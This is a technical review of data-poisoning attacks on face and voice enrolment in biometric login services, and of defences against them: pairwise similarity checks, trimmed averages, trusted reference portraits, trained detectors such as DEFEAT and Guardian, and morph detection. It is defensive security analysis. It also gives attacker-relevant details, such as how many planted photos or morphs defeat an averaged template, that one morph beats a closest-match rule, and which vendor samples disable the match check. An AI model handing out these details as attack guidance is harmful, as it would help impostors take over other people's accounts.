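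Most research on mislabelled face photos assumes that the majority of photos under a name show the right person. Researchers typically collect photos by searching the web for a name, and some of the results show other people. Dai and colleagues report that the makers of WebFace42M, a training collection of 42 million photos, dealt with this by keeping only the largest cluster in each name's folder. They found the clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups closely spaced points and leaves out isolated ones.

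*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to label test photos without human help. For each name, the program puts the match confidence for each pair of photos into a square table, scaled so that 0 means different people and 1 means the same person. When the photos are grouped by person, each person who appears several times ideally forms a block of ones. The program finds these blocks from the table's eigenvalues, which in this ideal case equal the block sizes. It keeps a name only if exactly one eigenvalue exceeds 4, and takes that block as the right person. After a majority vote among five commercial face-recognition services, the labels agreed with human ones for about 99.5% of celebrity photos and 97.8% of the harder athlete photos.

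Knott and colleagues discard a name if two people both have large blocks. For a registration service, the same pattern would be a warning of planted photos, but their cut-off, a second eigenvalue above 4, would be too lenient. Six photos of the owner and four of the attacker give eigenvalues of 6 and 4, so the program would treat the attacker's photos as a few strangers. It was designed to tolerate strangers because they are normal in web search results.

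Planted photos also differ from ordinary labelling errors in that they resemble one another. This affects another method from the cleaning literature, the neighbour-consistency score that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, use to judge whole collections. For each photo, they find the $k$ most similar photos in a sample of about 1,000 people and calculate the share that carries the same name:

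$$c_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i] .$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the group of nearest neighbours, $y$ is the name on a photo, and the bracket is 1 if the names agree and 0 otherwise. To simulate errors, they gave between 2% and 40% of the photos random wrong names. Random errors scatter a person's photos over many names, so a misfiled photo rarely shares its wrong name with another photo of the same person. If three photos of one attacker are planted under a victim's name, however, each has the other two as neighbours with the same name. A cleaning method that works well on random errors may therefore do worse against an attacker.

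Searching for neighbours across all users has one advantage over searching a single registration set. If the attacker has his own account, the photos most similar to his planted ones include those registered under his name. This shows which of the two groups is suspicious and gives investigators a lead. The search doesn't help if he has never registered, and a twin or a customer with two accounts would produce the same pattern.

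Research on cleaning face datasets also shows that a similarity threshold set on one dataset can work badly on another. Dai and colleagues wanted to know which people in a standard test collection also appeared in WebFace42M. To set the threshold, they searched WebFace42M for 4,000 of its faces, with each face's own entry hidden, and chose the value at which only 0.1% were wrongly reported as present. At that rate, the search would have wrongly reported about four of the roughly 3,500 people in the test collection. It reported 510 people, but human reviewers confirmed only 69.2% of the 100 they checked. Although some of the others may have been correct but hard to confirm, the gap is large enough to suggest that an operator should calibrate a consistency check on registrations from the service that will use it.

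### Averages that resist outliers

An operator can also make the template less sensitive to a few wrong photos. Dias and colleagues represent each person in their collection with a trimmed average. They average all of a person's embeddings, rank the photos by similarity to that average, keep the top 80% and average again. With ten registration photos, this drops the two least similar to the first average.

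The table below applies the procedure to the example with similarities of 0.6 and 0. The scores are those of a fresh login photo.

| Planted photos of 10 | Attacker, plain average | Attacker, trimmed average | Owner, trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

With a match threshold of 0.35, four planted photos no longer let the attacker in. But trimming also favors whoever has more photos. If six photos are planted, it drops two of the owner's four, and the owner can't log in. A plain average would still have accepted both people, with a score of 0.40 for the owner.

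The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the embeddings, behaves similarly. If every photo of the same person produced the same embedding, the median would equal the owner's embedding as long as more than half of the photos were genuine. When a person's embeddings vary from photo to photo, the median is only partly protected against the attacker's photos.

Trimming can make it harder for honest users to log in, and false alarm rates don't measure this. The two photos that fit worst may be the only ones that show the user with glasses or without a beard, and dropping them makes the system less likely to recognize the user with that look. A service that trims should also report large disagreements between photos to its staff, because if it only repairs the template, the attacker is free to try again.

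Many systems already give some photos more weight than others, but for a different reason. According to the review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), plain averaging can dilute the useful information because it weights poor or redundant images the same as good ones. Newer methods learn which images deserve more weight. The method in *TransFIRA+* (2026) predicts how recognisable each face image is, discards those the extractor is predicted to confuse with somebody else, and weights the rest by their predicted closeness to the centre of the person's images.

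Weighting photos by quality helps with blurred video frames but offers little protection against a planted photo, which can be sharp and easy to recognise as the attacker. If the owner's photos are dim, quality weighting could even increase the attacker's share of the template. To resist planted photos, the weights have to depend on how well each photo agrees with the others.

### A simple detector on two collections

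Cole and colleagues tested a distance-based check before they tried a neural network. They calculated three figures for each user: the largest distance between two of the user's own embeddings, the smallest distance from any of them to another user's embedding, and the mean distance to other users' embeddings. They measured distance by adding up the absolute differences between two embeddings across all 128 numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compared the three figures with those of examples known to be poisoned or clean, and gave each user the majority label among the five most similar examples.

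The detector made no mistakes on the uniform FEI photos when attackers were chosen at random, apparently with the researchers' default of five planted photos in ten. It did worse on LFW's varied celebrity photos, especially when the attacker looked like the victim. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 2.04% across the experiments.

At the upper end, 2.04%, a service with 100,000 honest registrations would stop about 2,000 people. The number could be higher, because Cole and colleagues calculate their measures per photo rather than per registration set. A service that stopped a registration whenever the detector flagged any one of ten photos could stop more than 2.04% of honest registrations.

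Of the three figures, the largest distance within the user's own set is probably the most useful for detection. It is much the same as the lowest-pair rule. Cole and colleagues found that the smallest distance to other users was sometimes similar for poisoned and clean sets, although they had expected a poisoned set to spread out and so come closer to other users. This is probably because strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles, so the attacker's photos are about as far from everyone else's as the owner's are. The smallest distance also shrinks as a service gains users, because there are more people who might look similar. A detector trained with 158 people on file would therefore need new examples before it could work with a million.

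Cole and colleagues attribute the weaker LFW result to complex backgrounds, but these probably explain only a small part of it, since the software crops each picture to the face. The FEI photos vary mainly in pose and expression, whereas LFW photos of one celebrity may be taken years apart with different cameras, lighting, hair and make-up. The two least similar photos of a genuine user can therefore be almost as dissimilar as photos of two strangers. Photos of strangers are about as dissimilar in LFW as in FEI, so there is less room for a threshold between the two cases.

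The age of the extractor probably contributed as well. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) compares extractors at deciding from search results whether a person is on file. Accuracy ranged from 87.80% with FaceNet, the extractor in Cole and colleagues' experiment, to 98.58% with the newer AdaFace. When the researchers reduced the pictures' resolution, FaceNet's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The task is different, but the results suggest that the same three distances would separate owners from attackers better with a current extractor.

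A service can also reduce the spread by taking all registration photos in one session. *Efficient aggregation of face embeddings for decentralized face recognition deployments (extended version)* (2022) describes this as convenient for both sides, since the user only has to turn their head in front of a camera for a few seconds. With the same light, hair and camera in every picture, the operator can set a stricter threshold without rejecting more honest users. However, the template will have less variety, so the system may reject the user more often later, when they have new glasses or are in poor light.

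### Adding a trusted reference

If the service also has a trusted reference, such as the portrait on a passport chip, it can compare every registration photo with that. With $r$ as the embedding of the reference, the check becomes

$$S_{\text{reference}} = \min_i \cos(e_i, r) .$$

Unlike comparing the photos with one another, comparing each photo with a trusted reference shows which of two groups belongs to the owner, even if the owner has only one photo left, and catches an attacker who has replaced the whole set. It also needs only ten comparisons for ten photos, instead of 45.

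The service has to compare each photo with the reference separately. If it compared the average of the ten photos instead, three planted photos would lower the score only from 0.75 to 0.67 in the example above, and the set would pass.

A service can also combine the trusted reference with pairwise comparison. *ONOT* (2024), which presents a collection of computer-generated portraits, started with 64 images of each supposed person and kept the largest group in which all the images matched one another and at least one met the standards for passport photos. There, the passport-style image only guarantees quality. If a service instead required the group to contain the trusted reference, the rule would select the owner's photos even when they were in the minority.

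Companies already use document portraits this way for existing customers. Entrust's *Facial Similarity reports* describes comparing a customer's new live photo with the identity document that the company captured when the customer first joined. Whether this reference can be trusted depends on how the company obtained the document. If the user uploaded a picture of a passport page together with the registration photos, an attacker who could replace the photos could replace the page too. The issuing state digitally signs the portrait on a passport chip, so later changes to it can be detected.

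The signature doesn't help if the portrait was already false when the state issued the passport. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) deals with manipulated portraits presented to border guards. An attacker can also try to get his own face stored under somebody else's name, which *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) calls the simplest form of poisoning. If his face becomes the reference, the check approves his photos and rejects the owner's. Alternatively, he can use an image that matches two people.

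Large age gaps between photos and poor image quality can cause a system to reject honest users. A passport photo can be ten years old, and Knott and colleagues list extreme age differences and very low resolution among the conditions in which face-recognition services perform poorly. Dai and colleagues cite a system that wrongly rejected 0.34% of genuine comparisons with visa photos but 0.88% with lower-quality border photos, at the same false match rate of one in a million.

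An old or blurred reference moderately lowers the scores of all ten photos. If an attacker has planted only a few photos, those score near 0 and the rest still match. Replacing all ten lowers every score almost to 0 when the attacker and the registered person are unrelated. A moderate drop across the whole set is therefore a good reason for the operator to ask for a better reference before accusing anyone.

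An image from an earlier login avoids most of these difficulties, because it is recent and often comes from the same camera. It is trustworthy only if the user also proved their identity by some other means during that login, since an attacker may have been the one who logged in if only the face was checked. New customers have no earlier login, and some have no passport with a chip. Unless the account is valuable, it seems reasonable to ask for a document only if something looks odd when the photos are compared with one another.

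### What commercial services check

Many operators rent their face-recognition software from a cloud provider. Providers differ in what they do when an operator attaches several faces to one user.

| Service | Most photos per user | Test before adding a photo | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 100 | Match with the user's existing faces | 75 of 100 |
| Tencent Cloud | 5 | Similarity to an existing face | 60 of 100 |
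| Microsoft Face | 248 | None listed | None |

The figures for Amazon come from *AssociateFaces*, a manual page from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The threshold applies only to a user who already has at least one face, so the first photo sets the standard for later ones. If the first photo is the attacker's, the service will tend to refuse the owner's. AWS does not specify whether the service compares the photos with one another when an app sends all ten for a new user in a single request. It would be safer to attach one photo that has already matched a trusted reference and then add the others.

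This test is also easy to switch off. The Java sample in AWS's *Associating faces to a user* sets the threshold to 0, so a developer who copies it gets no protection from the test. The Python sample leaves the setting out, so the default of 75 applies. A sample response on the same page shows the service rejecting a face because its match confidence is about 0.94 out of 100.

By default, attaching a face to a user's record requires less similarity than finding that user in a search, so a photo can be added to the record without being similar enough to find the user. The default threshold for searching among users is 80, according to AWS, and a sample registration procedure in AWS's *使用 Amazon Rekognition 进行身份验证* uses 99 to check whether a new customer is already on file. It would make more sense for attaching to have the higher threshold, because a wrong photo in the record affects every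 later login, while a wrong search result affects one request. These scores aren't cosine similarities, so an operator can't compare them with the thresholds given earlier.

Tencent Cloud's *CreateFace*, updated in May 2026, requires a new photo to resemble "an existing face of the person". One match is apparently enough, even if the photo doesn't match the other faces on file, which makes this check weaker than comparing all pairs. For a different function, Tencent Cloud recommends treating two faces as the same person only if they score at least 70, a threshold for which it gives a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. If both functions use the same scale, *CreateFace*'s default threshold of 60 accepts strangers at a higher rate.

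Microsoft's *PersonGroup Person* documentation for its Face service lists errors for unreadable files, missing faces and pictures with several faces, but none for a face that doesn't match the person's other photos. *Use the PersonDirectory data structure (preview)* is Microsoft's guide to a newer way of storing data about people, and its steps for adding faces also don't include such a check. However, the guide describes a separate function that checks whether a face belongs to a registered person, so a developer can call that function first and add the photo only if the face matches.

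Few providers seem to offer the whole check as a finished product. Alibaba Cloud's *FACE_CROSS_COMPARE* comes close. It tests whether three face images belong to the same person. An operator with ten photos would need at least 17 calls to compare all 45 pairs, because each call takes three photos and each photo must appear in at least five calls to be compared with the other nine.

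## Training a detector on poisoned registration sets

A trained detector learns its rule from examples, whereas a person chooses the rule and threshold when a service compares photos by similarity. To train one, a developer mixes two people's photos in some registration sets, leaves the others clean, and trains a program to tell the mixed sets from the clean ones. Cole and colleagues built such a detector after their three distance measures did poorly on the varied celebrity photos of LFW. They named it DEFEAT, short for "Deep-neural-network and Embedded FEAture-based deTector".

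### How DEFEAT works

DEFEAT runs before the system stores a template. It takes FaceNet's 128-number embeddings of two photos from one registration set and joins them end to end. Cole and colleagues found that the network separated poisoned from clean sets much better with two embeddings at a time than with one.

Each pair in the training data carries a label:

| Photos in the pair | Label |
|---|---|
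| Two of a user whom nobody attacked | Pristine |
| Two of a victim | Infected |
| Two of an attacker | Infected |
| One of an attacker and one of his victim | Infected |

Each pair of photos takes the label of the registration set it came from, so two genuine photos of a victim count as infected if the set also contains planted photos.

The pairs go into a network of 25 layers with 256 units each. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result on if it is positive. During training, a random fifth of the units are switched off at each step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual examples. The last layer outputs the estimated probability that the set is infected.

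A nearest-neighbour classifier makes the final decision. It compares the user with known examples on the network's probability, the three distances from the simpler detector, and the entropy of the user's embeddings, a measure of how unpredictable their values are. It then takes the majority label of the five most similar examples. The network's probability has the most weight in this comparison, and the entropy has only about 5%.

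If DEFEAT raises an alarm, a person must look at the photos before the registration can proceed. The detector takes about 70 milliseconds to check each photo. Cole and colleagues suggest that an outside security company could run it, since it needs only embeddings, not the photos themselves. Withholding the photos protects users less than it seems to, because anyone with the same extractor can recognise a person from an embedding.

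### The results

Cole and colleagues planted one to five attacker photos among ten, using the LFW collection and both random and look-alike attackers. DEFEAT labelled more than 90% of all test photos correctly in all of these tests, and more than 99% when close to half the photos were planted. On the more uniform FEI photos with random attackers, both DEFEAT and the simpler detector made no mistakes.

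The false alarm rate was between 0 and 1.11%, so its upper end was about half that of the simpler detector.

As with the simpler detector, these figures are per photo. The test photos came in equal numbers from victims, attackers and clean users, and the correct answer for both victims and attackers was "infected", so a detector that always raised the alarm would have been right 67% of the time. LFW supplied only about 53 clean users, with five test photos each. A false alarm rate of 1.11% therefore amounts to about three photos, and the rate at a real service could easily be several times higher or lower.

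### Two photos of a victim are an ordinary pair

The labels make sense if Cole and colleagues are right that the extractor merges two faces registered under one name, because its output would then contain a trace of the attacker even when both photos are of the victim.

A trained extractor computes each photo's embedding separately, so two photos of the victim give the detector network the same input whether the registration set is clean or poisoned. The correct label, however, changes from pristine to infected. No network can determine the label from such a pair for a person who was not in its training data.

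This affects a large part of the training data. All 45 pairs from a poisoned set of ten photos carry the label "infected".

| Planted photos of 10 | Pairs showing two people | Pairs showing one person | Share of "infected" pairs that look genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 29 | 64% |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 53% |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 47% |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 44% |

The paper is unclear about whether the extractor was retrained. Cole and colleagues write in one place that they trained FaceNet on the registration photos, and in another that they used a pretrained version. They probably mean that they trained the classifier on top of it. The separate clusters in their plot also suggest that the extractor didn't change. If they did retrain it, the two faces could really have merged, but the results would then have little bearing on a service that doesn't retrain its extractor when a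 user registers.

DEFEAT scored above 90% even though so many of its examples were uninformative, possibly because the network simply learned who the victims were. Cole and colleagues trained it on ten photos of each victim and each clean user, then tested it on the remaining photos of the same people. A new photo of a victim has an embedding close to the old ones, so a network that had learned to label everything in that region as infected would be right without comparing any photos. With about 1.6 million weights in its 25 layers and only about 4,800 pairs in the LFW training sets, the network certainly had the capacity to do this.

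Another possibility is that the network learned from the mixed pairs to recognise when two embeddings belong to different people. Cole described it this way in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Service*, a November 2021 blog post from Chameleon, the research cloud that hosted the experiments. In that account, the network outputs the probability that the two embeddings come from different people. The program runs it on every ordered pair, 90 for ten photos, and passes the mean, median, range and standard deviation of the results to the nearest-neighbour classifier. This design is sensible, but it doesn't match the labels in the paper, because a network that tests for two people should learn to classify two photos of a victim as the same person.

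The distances in the final stage may also have done some of the work.

The published results don't show whether the network learned to detect the attack or memorised the people involved. Accuracy would rise with the number of planted photos in either case, because the network receives both more mixed pairs and more photos of each attacker. The good results against look-alikes fit memorisation slightly better. A look-alike's embeddings are closer to the victim's, which makes any comparison harder but reduces accuracy much less if the network has memorised both faces. Cole and colleagues could test this by giving the trained network clean registration sets from its former victims. If it still classified them as infected, it would have memorised the people.

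The difference matters to an operator because almost everyone who registers is new to the detector. If DEFEAT memorised the people it was trained on, its network can't help judge a new user's photos, and the operator can rely only on the distances.

### Guardian, the same idea for voices

Better evidence comes from voice recognition, where systems also turn each sample into an embedding. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) tested a similar detector called Guardian. Lin had also worked on DEFEAT. The study's main extractor, Deep Speaker, represents each recording as 512 numbers, and the system averages the embeddings of ten recordings. An attacker who replaced five of the ten could log in 88% of the time.

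Li and colleagues first plotted the embeddings of more than 1,100 accounts in two dimensions, with one colour for attacked accounts and another for normal ones. The colours were thoroughly mixed, and they concluded that simple comparisons wouldn't find the attackers. The plot doesn't justify this conclusion, because even if every attacked account contained two completely different voices, each voice would form an ordinary cluster among the others. Detection depends on the distance between recordings in the same account, which a plot with only two colours doesn't show.

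Guardian arranges two embeddings in a square of 32 rows and 32 columns. The first row holds the first 32 numbers of one embedding, the second row holds the first 32 of the other, and the rows continue to alternate. This puts matching numbers next to each other, so a convolutional network, which moves small filters across the square, can compare the two embeddings number by number. In DEFEAT's input, matching numbers are 128 places apart, and the network has to learn which ones belong together.

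For each account, Guardian computes a probability for each of ten randomly chosen pairs. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares these ten probabilities with those of known accounts and takes a majority vote among the 11 closest accounts.

Guardian's results are more credible than DEFEAT's for two reasons. For attacked accounts in the training data, Li and colleagues deliberately paired the attacker's recordings with the victim's, so the label matches the input. They also trained on 1,172 speakers and evaluated on 1,166 others, so Guardian can't have succeeded by memorizing individual voices.

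| Test of Guardian | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of accounts attacked | 94.4% | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| 10% of accounts attacked | 93.9% | 91.0% | 5.8% |
| One pair per account instead of ten | 86.6% | 45.8% | 11.3% |
| Single embeddings instead of pairs | 66.3% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisier recordings | 86.3% | 83.1% | 13.5% |
| Extractor trained on clean data | 97.0% | 98.1% | 3.1% |

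The row for single embeddings supports the objection to DEFEAT's labels. Without pairs, Guardian flagged 35% of attacked accounts and 32% of normal ones, hardly better than guessing. A planted recording is an ordinary recording of somebody, so a detector can find almost nothing unusual in it without comparing it with another recording.

Guardian probably learned to test whether two recordings come from the same person. If five of an account's ten recordings are planted, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain two speakers, so a perfect test of this kind would catch 56% of attacked accounts from one random pair. Guardian caught 46%. With ten random pairs, at least one almost always contains both voices, and Guardian's detection rate rose to 95%. One would also expect such a test to miss most attacks that use computer-made imitations of the victim's voice, and Guardian caught only 13.6% of these.

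Only the last row of the table, where the extractor was clean, describes the attack that a registration service normally faces. Li and colleagues noted in their tests of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri that such systems don't retrain their networks when a user registers. For the other rows, they had also poisoned the extractor by labelling attackers' recordings with the names of some of the speakers in its training data. Guardian did better with the clean extractor, probably because that extractor kept the two voices further apart.

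On VoxCeleb, whose recordings have more background noise, Deep Speaker recognised speakers correctly only 88% of the time, and Guardian stopped more than one in eight honest users. Like any detector that works on embeddings, Guardian can't correct for an extractor that mistakes one speaker for another.

Li and colleagues also compared Guardian with a fully connected network, the type used in DEFEAT, and found that the network was only 64% accurate. The network received single embeddings, whereas DEFEAT depends on pairs, so this result does not measure DEFEAT's accuracy. The network also lacked Guardian's balanced training data and did not combine several predictions as Guardian does. Guardian's accuracy fell to 66% without pairs, so most of its lead probably comes from the pairing rather than the convolutional layers.

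### Why accuracy misleads

Guardian was hard to train in its main experiment because only 5% of accounts were attacked, or about one for every 20 normal accounts. Li and colleagues therefore trained four versions of Deep Speaker with different victims and pooled the attacked accounts, which raised the ratio to about one to five. Without this step, Guardian's accuracy was slightly higher, at 96.0%, but its detection rate was only 26.6%.

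The contradiction disappears if one counts accounts. Out of 1,000, 50 are attacked:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Honest users stopped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that never raises an alarm | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Guardian without rebalancing | 13 | 37 | 6 | 96% |
| Guardian with rebalancing | 48 | 2 | 54 | 94% |

A program that flags no one is 95% accurate here, because only 5% of users are attackers. With rebalancing, Guardian catches 35 more attackers but stops 48 more honest users, so its accuracy goes down. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a detector, and separate detection and false alarm rates are more useful.

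Rebalancing also raised the false alarm rate from 0.6% to 5.7%. If one registration in 10,000 were poisoned, there would be ten attacks among 100,000 registrations. If the rates carried over, the version without rebalancing would catch about three of them and stop 600 honest users, while the rebalanced version would catch nine or ten and stop 5,700. Some operators would reasonably prefer the version without rebalancing, despite its much lower detection rate.

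Rebalancing may mainly have made the detector more likely to raise an alarm, rather than better at telling attacked accounts from clean ones. When attacked accounts are rare among the stored examples, they seldom form a majority of the 11 nearest neighbours, so adding more of them directly shifts the vote towards an alarm. To find out whether the detector improved, Li and colleagues would have had to compare the detection rates of both versions at the same false alarm rate.

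Training several extractors was necessary only because each one was poisoned with a different group of victims. With a fixed extractor, a developer can create as many poisoned sets as the training requires by mixing the stored embeddings of any two people, which takes very little computation.

### The comparison with a plain threshold

A detector is worth training only if it catches attackers that a similarity threshold misses. Li and colleagues partly tested this. They averaged the cosine similarities of all 45 pairs for each account and set a threshold that 95% of normal accounts passed. Guardian caught 27% of the attackers whose voices were similar enough to their victims' to pass as well. When Li and colleagues instead selected attackers using a measure based on how widely an account's embeddings scatter, Guardian caught 60%.

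They concluded that Guardian is superior to simple similarity measures, but this doesn't follow, because they don't report how many attackers the cosine threshold caught on its own, or how many of the attackers Guardian missed it would have caught. The comparison would have been easy to make, because the threshold wrongly stops 5% of honest users and Guardian stops about the same share. If the threshold also catches 95% of attackers, Guardian gets the same result with a more complicated method.

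The 27% suggests that Guardian detects something the average similarity misses, since Guardian flags only about 6% of normal accounts. Part of its advantage may come from the average being a weak measure. A rule based on the least similar pair, or on the best split into two groups, might have caught some of the same attackers without training.

Using Guardian and the threshold together would stop nearly 11% of honest users if each check stops different ones. Almost three quarters of the attackers with very similar voices would still get through. Attackers of the same sex as the victim had no advantage and were detected 96.7% of the time, so the difficult cases are people whose voices are unusually alike. For faces, the equivalent cases are probably siblings and twins.

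### Later work

As of the end of 2026, nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the DEFEAT experiment on faces or published a successor for ordinary planted photos. Cole (2021), a doctoral dissertation advised by Lin, reports the same result, a detection accuracy above 90%. *Detecting targeted data poisoning attacks on deep neural networks*, another doctoral report from the University of Missouri, reports accuracy above 95% in most cases for its defences for face login and deepfake detection. Because it comes from the same university, it does not replace an independent test.

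The closest face research, *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022), describes a classifier that recognises the distortions artificial noise leaves in an image. Its developers trained it on general pictures without faces so that it wouldn't depend on a particular face collection. It therefore can't memorise people, which is the main worry with DEFEAT, but it also can't detect a plain photo of the attacker, which has no such distortions.

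At Deakin University in Australia, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues have continued the research on voices. Their *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (2024) proposed a new framework against planted recordings. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) then changed how Guardian chooses its pairs. The new method divides an account's recordings into two halves and pairs each recording in one half with one in the other. It then shifts one half by one place and pairs them again, so ten recordings give ten pairs and each recording appears in exactly two.

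This should help most when only one recording is planted. Ten pairs drawn independently at random would miss it about one time in nine, whereas the new method always includes it. But Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test that case, since they replaced half the recordings in each attacked account. Their set-up is much the same as Guardian's. In both, the attacker reaches about 5% of accounts and replaces half the recordings in each. Yet Mohammadi and colleagues criticise Guardian for assuming that half the data is poisoned, and describe their own figure of 5% as more realistic.

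They report a detection rate of up to 95% on accounts held out of the training data. Their test on LibriSpeech, which Li and colleagues also used, had 534 accounts. If 5% of these were attacked, the detection rate is based on about 27 accounts, and each one changes it by almost four percentage points.

With ten photos, there is little reason to sample pairs at all, because comparing all 45 is so quick.

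An operator who still wants a trained detector could give it the 45 similarities, sorted from lowest to highest, instead of the raw embeddings. The detector then could not directly recognise who is in the photos, and the order in which the user supplied them would not matter. It could learn that one poor match among the 45 usually means an awkward photo, while nine poor matches that all involve the same photo may mean a stranger, provided the input also records which two photos each similarity compares. Adding each photo's head angle and sharpness might help it avoid flagging a genuine profile view. Such a detector would have few weights to train, and the plain rules would be the obvious baseline to beat at the same false alarm rate.

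## Catching blended, disguised and altered images

Plain similarity rules and trained detectors both rely on a gap between two people's embeddings, and an image whose embedding lies between them closes that gap. Suppose again that two photos of one person have a similarity of 0.6 and photos of strangers 0, and that a morph's embedding lies exactly halfway between those of one photo of the owner and one of the attacker. Its similarity to any other photo of either person is then 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.42. An honest user's profile view or dimly lit photo might well get the same score, so a threshold strict enough to catch the morph would also stop many honest users.

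With an average of ten photos and a match threshold of 0.35, the attacker in this example needs seven morphs, compared with four plain photos, because only part of a morph's embedding points towards him. Under the closest-match rule, one morph is enough, since his login photo scores 0.42 against it. If he replaces all ten photos with different morphs of the same two people, the morphs resemble one another as closely as genuine photos do. The averaged template then accepts both people with a score of 0.53.

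### Images that match two people

In *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin explain the weakness using the angles between face embeddings. Embeddings of the same person were typically 40 to 60 degrees apart. An ideal attack image, with an embedding halfway between those of two strangers, is only 45 degrees from each, so the system can't distinguish it from an ordinary photo of either person.

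Researchers tried three ways of obtaining images that resemble two people: searching 2.8 million real photos for somebody who looked like both, blending two pictures, and generating new faces from a chosen embedding. The search would have needed an implausibly large collection to succeed, but the other two methods produced effective attacks. These images also fooled extractors that weren't used to make them, so keeping an extractor secret isn't enough protection.

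Better face recognition hasn't solved the problem either. *FATE MORPH*, an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests both ordinary recognition software and morph detectors on morphs. It counts a morph as successful if both people blended in it match it at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Leading developers' software now rejects far fewer genuine users than it did seven years ago, but its resistance to morphs has improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This is probably because an extractor that recognises people despite ageing and bad lighting also tolerates the differences between a morph and a real photo.

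### Detecting a morph

Single-image detectors examine only the suspicious image for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris or nostrils, skin texture that changes across the face, inconsistent lighting, or signs that someone has saved the file twice. Differential detectors compare the suspicious image with a second one known to be genuine, usually a live capture.

NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1% if their developers had trained them on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall to well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs across different kinds of software. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST reported that one leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs at a false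 alarm rate of 1%.

These figures are more credible than most because NIST tests on images developers have never seen. Since attackers can choose their software, an operator should expect a single-image detector to perform closer to 40% than to 100%. Differential detectors work better on images made with new software because they mostly compare identities and don't depend on the traces one program leaves.

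The false alarm rate applies to single images, so a user who registers with ten photos has a higher chance of being wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine images and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of honest ten-photo sets. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on the same people, so the share would be lower. NIST's public ranking uses a stricter setting, at which detectors wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine images, but that could still affect about 3% of ten-photo sets. A service would do better to combine the ten scores than to stop a registration whenever one photo looks suspicious.

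Research papers often report better results than NIST does. *Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Similarity Score Patterns* (2025) uses demorphing, which tries to subtract the live person's face from the suspicious image to reveal any other face blended into it. The method repeats the subtraction at several strengths and examines how the similarity scores change. On research datasets, its equal error rate was at most 4%, but to miss only one morph in a thousand, it had to flag about 11% of genuine images. That would be far too many for a service with mostly honest users.

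Detection is likely to get harder as attackers adopt diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators. These models produce the morphs that are hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, a report on a May 2026 workshop. One response, a method called SelfMAD, trains detectors on simulated traces of blending instead of finished morphs, which helps them catch morphs made with unfamiliar software. Another compares the suspicious photo with a short video, ignoring blurred frames. A registration service that already films the user for a liveness check could do the same.

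### What to do with a suspicious photo

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, give guidance for passport offices and border authorities, much of which also applies to online services. They point out that an ordinary face-recognition score may indicate a morph if it falls between the scores typical for photos of the same person and those typical for photos of strangers.

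Since an old passport photo or a poor camera can have the same effect, the guidance suggests taking a new, high-quality photo. If the new photo matches the earlier live capture well but still matches the suspicious image badly, image quality is no longer a good explanation, and neither is ageing if the suspicious image is recent. An online service could run the same test by asking the user for one more live photo, which takes an honest person less than a minute.

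The service can also search for the suspicious photo among all its customers. A genuine photo of an existing customer should match that customer very well and nobody else. A morph may match two customers, or match one customer with a lower score than usual. Ngan and Grother consider this search especially promising when somebody renews a document, and it needs no new software if the organisation already searches for duplicate accounts. However, it can't detect a morph if neither person is on file.

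Human reviewers often miss morphs. In a study presented at the May 2026 workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster. Telling people about morphs beforehand improved this by only about 10%, and other studies found that border officers did no better than the public. Reviewers are more useful if they know what to compare. Ngan and Grother recommend looking for scars, moles and ear shapes that appear in one picture but not the other. They also recommend checking the file's metadata for dates, places or the name of an editing program, though a careful attacker will have removed these.

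Nobody knows how common morphs are. Authorities found the known cases through ordinary border and immigration work. Ngan suggests running a detector in the background at first and investigating the flagged photos afterwards. This would let an operator measure its own false alarm rate before false alarms affect honest users. She and Grother regard trusted capture, such as photos taken by staff, as one of the most effective defences.

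### An insider who registers in disguise

An insider can also mislead the system by wearing something at registration. Because the registered face is his own and he cooperates with the attackers, no victim will complain. The danger is greatest for offices and other shared premises, where he can let several people in under his name.

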